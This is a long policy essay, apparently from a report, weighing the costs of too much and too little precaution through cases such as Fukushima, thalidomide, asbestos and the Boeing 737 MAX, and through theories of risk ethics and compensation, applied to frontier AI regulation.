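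Officials may become too cautious because the public blames them for only one of the mistakes. But they also face pressure in the other direction. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, point out that once an agency admits a danger, people expect it to act, and the industry concerned may accuse it of creating hysteria. The victims of a dangerous product can also go unnoticed if they fall ill decades later.

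### Closing reactors in Japan and Germany

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan stopped all its nuclear reactors within 14 months. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity became more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, asked whether people died because they could no longer afford to heat their homes.

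The study compared regions where electricity prices rose by different amounts. By the end of 2014 electricity cost 38 per cent more in the Tokyo region, which had got 28 per cent of its power from reactors, but only 15 per cent more in Chugoku, which had got 3 per cent. The dates of the increases depended on when the government approved each company's request, so local demand probably did not cause them. In 21 large cities, households used about 3 per cent less electricity two months after a 10 per cent price rise. Cold weather also became deadlier where electricity was more expensive, mainly through heart and circulatory disease.

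Neidell and colleagues estimate that there were 1,280 extra deaths in the cities between 2011 and 2014. The cities contain 28 per cent of Japan's population, so the national figure would be over 4,500 if people elsewhere responded in the same way. By one projection, Fukushima's radiation will eventually kill 130 people. The evacuation had killed an estimated 1,232 by March 2015. It was itself a precaution, although the radiation might have killed more people without it.

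The comparison is slightly misleading. Closing the other reactors could not undo the accident at Fukushima. It lowered the chance of another accident, but the study does not estimate by how much. On the other hand, the study also leaves out deaths from the air pollution that the extra fossil fuels caused. Since people died because of the price, the government might have prevented some deaths by subsidising heating while keeping the reactors closed.

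Germany closed eight of its 17 nuclear reactors in 2011 and two more by 2017, and the main harm was pollution. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to predict how much each power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that the closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of it, and imports, gas and lignite replaced most of the rest.

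In the working paper, Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the closures cost Germany $12.2 billion a year. Most of this came from about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, valued at $7.9 million each. When they used readings from pollution monitors instead of the plants' reported emissions, the cost of the deaths fell from $8.7 billion to $4.3 billion. In the published version, they put the total at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

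The working paper assumes that the reactors would otherwise have run for 21 more years and that an accident would cost $750 billion, the highest estimate for Fukushima. At $12 billion a year, the lower risk of an accident would then justify the closures only if the chance of such an accident in Germany over the 21 years was at least about one in three. With the published range of costs, the chance needed falls to between 10 and 25 per cent. By one estimate that Jarvis and colleagues cite, the whole world has an even chance of an accident on that scale every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of the world's reactors, so on that estimate its own chance over 21 years was about 1 per cent at most. Even at the lowest published cost, an accident would have to do about $7 trillion of damage for the closures to break even on average.

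Good evidence supports Sunstein's objection that precaution against one risk can create another. Yet in 2015, more than 81 per cent of Germans still supported the nuclear phase-out. Pollution slightly raises the risk of death for millions of people, but doctors cannot trace an individual heart attack to a particular coal plant.

### Thalidomide

The best-known success of precaution came when one American official held up the approval of thalidomide. The German company Chemie Grünenthal marketed the drug as a sedative without side effects, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), considered the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. About a year later, researchers in Germany and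 Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Germany took it off the market in November 1961, and Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*, but only about 17 in the United States. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) puts the number in Germany at more than 2,500. The United States had over four times as many births as West Germany, so at the German rate it would have had about 11,000 cases. The secretary of the Thalidomide Society, a British campaign group, suggested in The Independent that there could have been well over 16,000. Both estimates assume that Americans would have used the drug as widely as Europeans did, but preventing even a tenth of the lower number would be a large benefit from an 18-month delay.

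Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects when she refused to approve it. Her delay was so valuable because other countries were using the drug in the meantime and, in effect, testing it. The American cases came partly from thalidomide that mothers had obtained abroad and partly from a gap in the rules that let Richardson-Merrell give the drug to doctors for "investigational" use before approval. According to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024), the FDA at first thought only a few dozen had received it, but the real number was far higher.

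### The drugs that did not arrive

In 1962 Congress responded by giving the FDA control over clinical trials, which dealt with that gap. Congress also removed the 180-day limit on the agency's decisions and required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The effectiveness requirement would have done little to stop thalidomide, an effective sedative that the FDA had already kept off the market under the old law.

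Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, measured the effect of the 1962 drug amendments. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many would have appeared without the amendments, Peltzman fitted a model to the years 1948 to 1962, in which the number of new drugs rose with recent prescriptions and patients' recent spending on doctors. The model predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the amendments. He concluded that patients lost much more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all drug purchases.

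Peltzman's forecast of eight years from 15 observations is fragile. New drug introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, though his model accounts for that drop. Thalidomide might also have made companies and doctors more cautious without a new law, and Peltzman left the effects on safety to a separate study. But a comparison with Britain supports his conclusion. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, and only about half as many from 1966 to 1971. Later work that used the British industry as a control found that research productivity had fallen there too, but by less. The amendments probably explain a substantial part of the fall, but not all of it.

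People still disagree about whether the amendments did more good than harm. An article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* blames them for six decades of lost lives and calls this a worse tragedy than thalidomide itself. Ramachandran (2025) told a Senate committee that the FDA had helped shape and advance the biotechnology industry, citing the standards it set after 1962. Both effects are possible. Trustworthy evidence makes doctors more willing to prescribe a new drug, but a company has to pay for that evidence before the drug earns anything.

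*Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. A half-year delay would have cost about $1 trillion in the United States alone, according to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. This is a strong argument against slow approval, but not against requiring approval. The first vaccines still went through trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. Companies saved time by overlapping stages of the work and manufacturing doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked.

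### Ozone and asbestos

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. The first version required only large cuts, but governments strengthened it to a complete phase-out as the evidence improved and companies developed substitutes.

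The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that action on CFCs avoids 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Such estimates have to come from models of what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol. However, the chemistry and the link between ultraviolet light and skin cancer are well established, so the benefit is very likely enormous even if the figures are far off.

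Several circumstances made the CFC phase-out easier. A small number of chemical companies produced most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. These companies could expect to profit from selling substitutes. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, which reduced the advantage of free-riding.

Governments were slow to act on asbestos. A British factory inspector described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, and a government study found widespread lung disease among asbestos workers in 1930. Britain introduced dust controls in the 1930s. By 1960 doctors had linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that is almost always fatal, but Britain did not ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999. Because mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure, it still kills more than 2,000 people a year in Britain.

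The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* includes a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have meant about 34,000 fewer victims in the Netherlands and saved 41 billion guilders (nearly €19 billion). The estimate benefits from hindsight, but 1965 is a fair date to choose because the link between asbestos and mesothelioma was already widely accepted.

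Asbestos also shows how liability weakens when harm takes a long time to appear. Hundreds of thousands of Americans eventually sued, and Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. The trust that took over its liabilities has paid most claimants only a fraction of what their claims were worth. Managers who ignored the danger in the 1940s had usually retired or died before their companies had to pay.

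### Counting false alarms

A few famous cases cannot show how often precaution turns out to be unnecessary. The European Environment Agency's first volume on early warnings contained only cases of delayed action. Its editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution but found none suitable. To count such examples for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms.

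A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the suspected danger did not exist. Of the 88 cases, 28 were classified as real risks, including acid rain and ozone depletion. In 32 cases the science was still unsettled, and in 11 no regulator had acted. In seven, the critics had considered only one of several dangers, and in six the dispute was about trading one risk for another. That left four false alarms: saccharin, food irradiation, the crop disease Southern corn leaf blight, and swine flu.

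The response to swine flu was the most harmful of the four. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at an American base fell ill with a new strain and one died. President Ford, who said it was right to "gamble on the side of caution", decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme because the vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases of the disease and six deaths. The flu epidemic never came. An adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the danger was clearer. The official in charge reasonably worried that distributing it would then take too long, but storage would have kept most of the protection at far less risk.

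Hansen and Tickner's evidence does not support their broad conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. If all 32 unsettled cases proved harmless, there could be 36 false alarms instead of four. The 88 cases are also the ones critics wrote about, not a random sample of regulations, and Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify them differently.

A bigger problem is that the study assesses whether a danger was real, not whether the precaution did more good than harm. It does not count nuclear power as a false alarm, partly because reactors do pose risks and partly because the American halt in construction was never an official ban. Yet Germany's reactor closures probably caused more deaths than they prevented. The list would also omit any drug that a company never developed because trials were too expensive. The study better supports the narrower claim that critics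 are often wrong when they call a danger imaginary.

### Airliners and the Boeing 737 MAX

Commercial aviation has become very safe under the certification system that Amodei takes as his model. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Over roughly the same period, the number of passengers rose from about 300 million a year to more than 4 billion, so certification did not stop the industry from growing.

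No one can say how much of the improvement came from certification. Engines, radar and pilot training also got better, investigators learned from each crash, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid accidents. No large group of uncertified airliners exists for comparison.

The 737 MAX shows how certification can fail. Boeing launched it in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus. Its larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a commercial reason to present the plane as almost unchanged, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training.

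The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. During development Boeing made MCAS about four times more powerful, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. A congressional investigation later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and had described the result as catastrophic. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure while working on the FAA's behalf.

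A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. FAA analysts then estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 such crashes over the fleet's lifetime of several decades. The agency nevertheless let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, bringing the death toll to 346. China grounded the plane the next day and the United States two days after that.

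The 737 MAX disaster cost Boeing more than $20 billion, so its managers had a strong financial reason to prevent it. They still underestimated the danger under pressure from a competitor. This weakens the case for relying on expected losses alone, and also for letting a company do most of the testing for its own approval. Some delegation is hard to avoid, because the manufacturer knows the aircraft best. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf and banned companies from interfering with their work. Outside evaluators working inside an AI company would need similar protection, and they would also need to be told about late changes to a model.

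### How far the cases carry over to AI

The cases differ from frontier AI in ways that affect both the value of caution and its price.

| Technology | Can people undo the harm? | How soon it appears | Main producers | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Land may be unusable for decades | Days to decades | Utilities | Coal and gas, available at once but dirtier |
| New drugs | Sales can stop, but injuries remain | Days to years | Dozens of companies | Older drugs, sometimes none |
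| CFCs | The ozone layer recovers over decades | Decades | A few chemical companies | Available within years |
| Asbestos | No, the diseases are incurable | Decades | Many companies | Available for most uses |
| Airliners | Grounding stops further crashes | Immediately | Mainly two | Older aircraft |
| Frontier AI | Not if copies of a dangerous model spread | Minutes to years | A handful of companies | Older models and rivals' models |

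The losses from precaution depend largely on what people use instead. They were high in Germany because the substitute for nuclear power was coal, which is deadly. If a regulator delays a new AI model, most customers can keep using the previous one. If the new model would be worth $20 billion a year more than its predecessor, a 90-day delay costs about $5 billion. The delay is worthwhile if the extra testing lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than half a percentage point. But customers might switch to a foreign open model with weaker safeguards, which would be a dangerous substitute, as coal was. The losses would also be far larger if the delayed model could speed up something as valuable as the Covid-19 vaccines.

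Frontier AI looks more like CFCs or airliners than like asbestos because only a handful of companies develop it, so officials can inspect them. This advantage may not last. A CFC factory was large and expensive, but anyone can copy a model once its weights are public, and the computation needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling.

The record offers the least guidance on speed, because drugs and aircraft change slowly enough for tests to remain relevant. Schiller, who has co-authored proposals for reforming the FDA, testified to the Senate that drugs take an average of nine years to go from the first human trials to an application for approval. A review that long would be useless for AI models that change several times a year, but evaluators could be fast enough if they started work during training, much as vaccine makers overlapped their trials.

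Kelsey's delay also worked because thalidomide harmed only the families who took it. If the United States waited while another country released a dangerous model, Americans might learn from the resulting accidents, as they learned from the birth defects in Germany. They would learn nothing useful from a catastrophe that reached them too. Waiting therefore lets a country learn from small, local failures at little risk to itself, though people elsewhere are harmed. A country's caution protects it from a self-spreading cyberattack or an engineered pathogen only if other countries are careful too.

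Blocking a harmless model is usually easier to correct than releasing a dangerous one, since a regulator can approve the model later. A badly designed law is harder to correct than a mistaken refusal. The 1962 drug rules are still in force more than sixty years later, despite decades of argument about their drawbacks. Congress could give an AI law an expiry date, so that legislators would have to review the evidence before renewing it. But a deadlocked Congress could then let the protection lapse just as models were becoming more dangerous.

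## Who pays the price of progress

Too much caution and too little both lead to deaths, so any policy towards a powerful technology will have some victims. Some people conclude that a certain amount of harm is acceptable if the technology benefits people overall.

### The argument at its best

Every major technology has killed people, and nearly everyone is better off because earlier generations used it anyway. Wittasek (2026), in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*, notes that the first airmail service killed 32 of its roughly 230 pilots. Airlines now carry billions of passengers a year very safely. Worldwide life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900, to about 73 years, largely thanks to vaccines, drugs, clean water, fertiliser and electricity, most of which also injured people. A society that refused every technology with a death toll would have lost far more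 lives than it saved. The gains were also large enough that the winners could have compensated the victims and still been better off.

Sam Altman made a limited version of this argument about AI in October 2026. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his view that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He would not give those up for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse. He made an exception for the gravest dangers, including a serious loss of control over AI.

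He was right to make that exception, because history cannot support the argument for risks of that size. No one could be alive to look back on a technology that had killed everybody. However, the exception is hard to apply. A more capable model might help millions of people, but also make scams easier and slightly raise the chance of losing control, and a developer cannot release it with only the benefits.

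Anyone making this argument also has to show that the harm was necessary. Substitutes existed for most uses of asbestos, and many of its victims therefore died for very little progress.

### Calabresi's deity

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi used to offer his first-year students a bargain. An evil deity would give the country anything that made life more pleasant, as long as it did not save lives. In return, the deity would pick a thousand young men and women at random every year, and they would die horribly. Almost all the students refused. Calabresi then asked how the gift differed from the car, which he said killed some 55,000 people a year. Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010) reprints the passage from his 1985 book. (The American death toll was that high in the early 1970s, but by 1985 it was about 44,000.)

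A better answer than saying that cars also save lives by getting patients to hospital is that road deaths can be reduced, whereas the deity demands a fixed number of lives. Calabresi anticipated the hospital answer, and later in the discussion he allowed the gift to save lives too. Americans drive more than twice as far as they did in the early 1970s, yet road deaths had fallen to 39,254 by 2024 because of seat belts, safer cars, better roads and stricter drink-driving laws. Somebody in 1972 could have called all the deaths an unavoidable result of progress, but these precautions would have prevented many of them.

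This answer does not settle the question, because Americans still accept 39,000 traffic deaths a year. According to Wittasek, 7,080 of those killed in 2024 were pedestrians.

*Pricelessness and Life* (Keating, 2005) describes Calabresi's view as a tragic one, in which people sincerely believe that life is beyond price but have to trade it for other things, including convenience. One of Calabresi's examples was the road tunnel under Mont Blanc, which shortened the journey from Rome to Paris but was expected to kill about one man per kilometre during construction. Unlike the deity's victims, the tunnel workers were at least paid and could have refused the job.

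### A hundred deaths in three forms

Suppose a technology gives each of a million users $10,000 and on average kills 100 people. The risk could take three forms:

| | Users share the risk | Neighbours bear the risk | Everyone lives or dies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who might die | The users | A million neighbours, who gain nothing | The users, all at once |
| Risk to each exposed person | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
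| What happens | About 100 deaths | About 100 deaths | Almost certainly no deaths, otherwise a million |
| Can anyone compensate the families? | Yes | Yes | No, if the families are among the users |

Risk analysts often define risk as the statistically expected amount of harm. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists this as one of several definitions. By this definition the three forms are equally risky, but there are good reasons to treat them differently.

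American agencies value a life at $10 million. By that measure, a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is worth $1,000. A user who bears that risk receives $10,000, so he would probably accept it. A neighbour has no reason to accept it unless somebody pays her. Paying every neighbour $1,000 would cost $1 billion and leave the users with $9 billion.

A technology can pose the same risk of death to each user whether users die separately or all together. Someone who cared only about himself would have no reason to care which. But most people also care about their children, their friends and the survival of their town, and they would lose all of them at once in a shared disaster. Nobody would be left to learn from it either, whereas if users die one at a time, the survivors can notice the problem after ten deaths and stop. The shared risk is fairer in one respect, since nobody gets rich from a technology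 that killed somebody else.

The size of the risk matters as much as its form. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. At the same value of life, a 10 per cent risk of death would cost each user the equivalent of $1 million, a hundred times what the technology pays. Only a far larger benefit, such as a much longer life, could justify that risk. In the same week as Hubinger's warning, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives".

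### Compensation that nobody has to pay

The claim that winners could compensate losers comes from welfare economics. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change is an improvement if those who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. The Kaldor-Hicks test does not require them to pay. It underlies most cost-benefit analysis. The technology passes in all three forms, since the gains are $10 billion and the expected deaths are valued at $1 billion.

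It can be reasonable to leave out the payment, because a government makes thousands of decisions and somebody who loses from a new airport may gain from a new railway. If it approves every project that passes the test, most people should come out ahead over a lifetime, without the expense of tracing and paying each loser. But this defence fails for somebody killed by the first project, who cannot benefit from later ones. It also fails if the same people lose each time, for example because factories always go up in the poorest districts.

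Paying people beforehand works only for small risks. If the 100 expected deaths fell on 1,000 neighbours instead of a million, each would face a 1 in 10 chance of dying. At $10 million a life, compensation would still total $1 billion, or $1 million each, but many of the neighbours would refuse that offer, and some would refuse any amount. An analyst who values their lives at the usual figure would still report that the project passes the test.

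Paying compensation afterwards has a different limit, which is that a disaster can be too large to compensate. The users can easily pay $10 million to each of 100 families. If all the users died, damages at the same rate would total $10 trillion, a thousand times what the technology had earned them, and there might be nobody left to pay or receive the money.

### Prospects and outcomes

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, judge an action by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits it. They compare people's complaints one at a time rather than adding them up, so a million small benefits cannot together outweigh one death. They disagree about whether to judge a complaint by a person's prospects beforehand or by what eventually happens to somebody.

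If we judge the technology by each person's prospects, it is acceptable when the users share the risk, because each of them gets a good deal. It is also acceptable when they all live or die together, since that doesn't change their individual prospects. But the neighbours can reject a rule that exposes them to the risk without compensation, because a rule that paid them $1,000 each would still leave every user $9,000 better off.

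Judged by its outcomes, the technology is unacceptable whether the dead are users or neighbours, because about 100 people will almost certainly die and each of them loses far more than any one user gains. But the same reasoning would forbid driving to the beach. It also gives a strange result when everyone lives or dies together. If a complaint counts for less when it is unlikely that anyone will have it, the near-certain deaths of 100 separate people are harder to justify than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths. A theory that never adds up complaints has difficulty explaining what is especially bad about a catastrophe.

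Calabresi's deity is a problem for those who judge a risk by each person's prospects. About 40 million Americans were aged 15 to 24 in 1985, so each would have had roughly a 1 in 40,000 chance of being picked in a given year. Many would accept that chance for a sufficiently wonderful gift, so judging by prospects seems to permit a bargain that appalled the students. The philosopher Johann Frick, who defends judging by prospects, replies that every step of a plan has to be acceptable when somebody takes it. At some point the deity kills a particular person, who could certainly object, whereas a driver who sets off for work does not knowingly kill somebody at any step.

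Developing AI is like driving in this respect, because no developer plans to kill anyone. Frick's reply would therefore not rule out AI development, and the decision would depend on whether it improves each person's prospects.

### Rights against risk

Another approach starts from people's rights. If everyone has a right not to be killed, the next question is how large a chance of killing someone violates that right. Steigleder writes in *Risk and Rights* that the few attempts to answer this have not got beyond philosophical sketches.

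In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that banning every act that might injure someone would make ordinary life impossible. But he also rejected letting people do anything as long as they pay for the damage. Under that rule, people would live in fear of injury even if they knew they would be compensated, and no payment can compensate the dead. He therefore allowed a community to prohibit acts that are too dangerous, provided it compensates anyone whom the ban seriously disadvantages. His example was a person with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive.

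Nozick's rule shows that even a libertarian who distrusts the state can accept precaution. He had in mind compensation for people barred from activities that most people are free to do and that play an important part in their lives. Training a frontier model is hardly such an activity, so the rule probably doesn't require a government to pay AI developers if it stops them from training one.

Hansson also begins with a right not to be exposed to risk, but thinks it can be overridden provided the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Pedestrians accept some danger from other people's cars, and in return ambulances reach them and shops have food. The $10,000 technology meets this condition for users who share its risk, but not for neighbours who get nothing from it.

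Hansson's condition is stricter for AI developers than the Kaldor-Hicks test because AI would have to benefit everyone it puts at risk, not just make the world richer on average. A farmer in Malawi, whom nobody has consulted, bears the same risk of extinction as a shareholder in San Francisco, so he would need to benefit too. Cheap medical advice on his phone might be a considerable benefit, but whether it outweighs the risk depends on how large the risk is.

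Keating objects to trading lives at market prices even when the sums are right. Cost-benefit analysis lets convenience outweigh a few people's lives if enough people enjoy it. He thinks it is fair to put lives in significant danger only for something of comparable value. American safety law sometimes reflects this by requiring companies to reduce a risk as far as feasible, even when another dollar spent on safety prevents less than a dollar's worth of harm. Juries seem to agree with him, since lawyers who defend manufacturers know they are likely to lose if they tell a jury that a safer design cost too much.

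Keating acknowledges that the feasibility standard still lets the market decide which dangerous activities exist, because companies have to reduce the risk only until further reductions would threaten the activity's survival. This would be a serious gap for frontier AI, because a rule that protected the activity's survival would let developers continue even if no feasible precaution made a very capable model safe.

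### People who die waiting

Delay also harms people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, people who would otherwise have lived will die during any slowdown. He still wants to slow AI development to gain a year or two for safety work.

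Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops the moral case against long delays. About 170,000 people die every day. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people now have 40 years left on average. Successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

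(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

This figure is the point at which average life expectancy breaks even, and it depends heavily on the assumptions:

- Only people who are already alive count. The loss of all future generations adds nothing to the cost of extinction.
- The choice is between launching now and never launching.
- Superintelligence practically abolishes ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent.
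- A 1,400-year life is worth 35 times as much as a 40-year one. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin for double their remaining life or immediate death.
- The treatment reaches everyone. Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year although doctors know how to prevent and treat it.

Bostrom relaxes some of these assumptions later in the paper. When safety work can reduce the risk over time, the best delay in most of his models is between a few months and a few years, or zero if the risk is already low. He thinks the best time for a pause is often just after developers have built the system, when they can study it directly. He also warns that a badly run pause could drive the work to less careful countries or into military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban.

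Bostrom's daily death toll adds up to about 0.8 per cent of the world's population in a year. By the reasoning in Jones's example of a two-year delay, waiting one year would therefore lose at most as many lives as an extra 0.8 percentage points of extinction risk, even if superintelligence would have saved everyone who died. The real loss would probably be much smaller, since doctors and scientists could keep using existing models during the delay, and new drugs would still need trials. Amodei's extra year or two would be worth this loss if it lowered the risk of extinction by even 2 percentage points. A delay of fifty years would be much harder to defend on these grounds.

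Delay and haste harm different people. Suppose AI would add 20 years to everyone's life. By Bostrom's formula, a patient with two years to live gains from an immediate launch if the risk of catastrophe is below 91 per cent, while a child with 70 years left gains only if it is below 22 per cent. Bostrom therefore argues that giving priority to the worst off favours speed, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and cannot wait as long. This is a serious objection to the view that fairness always favours caution. But it holds only if the poor would actually receive the benefits, and it is weaker for poor children, who may have many years to lose.

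Bostrom does not claim that his result settles what policy should be. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. Including others could change the result in either direction. Counting future human generations makes extinction far worse. But Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. If those AIs count as winners, almost any risk to humans could pass the Kaldor-Hicks test.

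### Has the public agreed?

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, even for an operation that would clearly improve her chances. The mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom does not discuss consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban on superintelligence, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life.

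Nobody has held such a vote, and opinion polls are a poor replacement. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64 per cent of American adults held that view and only 8 per cent said AI was developing too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found 73 per cent somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). These answers make it hard to claim that Americans have agreed to the present pace, but they do not show what risk people would accept in return for a cure for cancer, because neither question offered them a trade.

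Americans are also a small part of the population at risk. In *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covered 32 countries, Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous. So a worldwide vote might go either way.

Using a chatbot does not show acceptance of a risk of extinction, because someone who stops using it runs the same risk as before. Developers might say that people consent by using their products, and use may well show acceptance of a chatbot's ordinary faults, as boarding an aircraft shows acceptance of a small chance of a crash. Majority consent also has a limit, because people who vote against the risk would still have to bear it. Democracies routinely impose smaller risks on minorities this way, but after most votes the losing side can campaign to reverse the decision, which would be impossible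 after extinction.

### Risks that nobody could have known

The law has to decide who pays when a product turns out to have a danger that nobody could have discovered when it went on sale. Under the European Union's otherwise strict product liability rules, the manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. The new directive lets member states remove it in some circumstances, one of the few points on which their rules may differ.

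The usual argument for the defence is that no company can take precautions against an unknowable danger or set aside the right amount of money for it, so liability would discourage new products without making them safer. The argument against it is that the company can spread the cost over all its customers, who benefit from the product, whereas the injured person has to bear it alone. A company that expects to pay for harm from unknown dangers also has more reason to look for those dangers. When the defence succeeds, the first victims bear the cost of their injuries, while the discovery of the danger protects everyone else.

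American law varies by state, but many courts hold manufacturers responsible only for dangers they could have known about. In 1982, New Jersey's highest court refused to let asbestos companies argue that they could not have known the dangers, reasoning that those who profit from a product should also pay for its unknown dangers. Two years later, the court largely confined that ruling to asbestos.

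AI developers might find the defence hard to use after a catastrophe, because they have warned of one. Wittasek points out that in May 2023 the heads of three of the largest AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2001 case about blood infected with hepatitis C, an English court held that producers who knew of a risk could not rely on the defence, even though no test could identify the infected bags. By the same reasoning, a developer that had warned of losing control could not escape liability by showing that no test would have revealed the problem in its model. Other courts might disagree, and the defence could still cover a kind of harm that nobody had imagined.

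The European defence also depends on what could be known while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. A company that runs its model on its own servers and keeps updating it may therefore have to keep up with new research on the model's dangers. A company that has published a model's weights has less control over the model afterwards, so it may be able to use the defence sooner.

### Vaccine injury funds

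Vaccines come closest to a technology whose users share the risk and then pay the victims. Nearly everyone benefits, but a very small number of people are seriously injured, and nobody can predict who. In the early 1980s, American parents sued the makers of the whooping cough vaccine over injuries they believed it had caused. Several companies stopped making it, and the country risked a shortage.

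Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation fund. It now works as follows:

1. The government collects a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against.
2. An injured person applies to a special court and does not have to prove that the company was careless or that the vaccine was defective.
3. If the injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it.
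4. The fund pays for medical care and lost earnings, with up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It pays $250,000 for a death.

The fund has paid out more than $5 billion. It actually pays the compensation that is only theoretical in the Kaldor-Hicks test, and it costs no more than a few dollars per dose. It is not especially generous. Congress set the payment for a death in 1986 and has never raised it, and inflation has cut its value by well over half.

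Compensation depends heavily on how a programme is designed. Congress created a separate American programme for emergency measures, which covers Covid-19 vaccines. People have only a year to apply, it pays nothing for pain and suffering, and taxpayers fund it rather than a charge on each dose. By 2025 it had received more than 13,000 claims related to Covid-19 and had paid only a few dozen, so compensation remained largely theoretical for most applicants.

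Governments could set up a similar fund for ordinary AI injuries. A charge of 1 per cent on Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $65 billion would raise $650 million. That would compensate for 2,600 deaths a year at the vaccine fund's rate, but only 65 at $10 million each. Officials would also need a list of injuries that AI can be presumed to cause. Causation is easier to presume for a seizure three days after an injection than for a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot.

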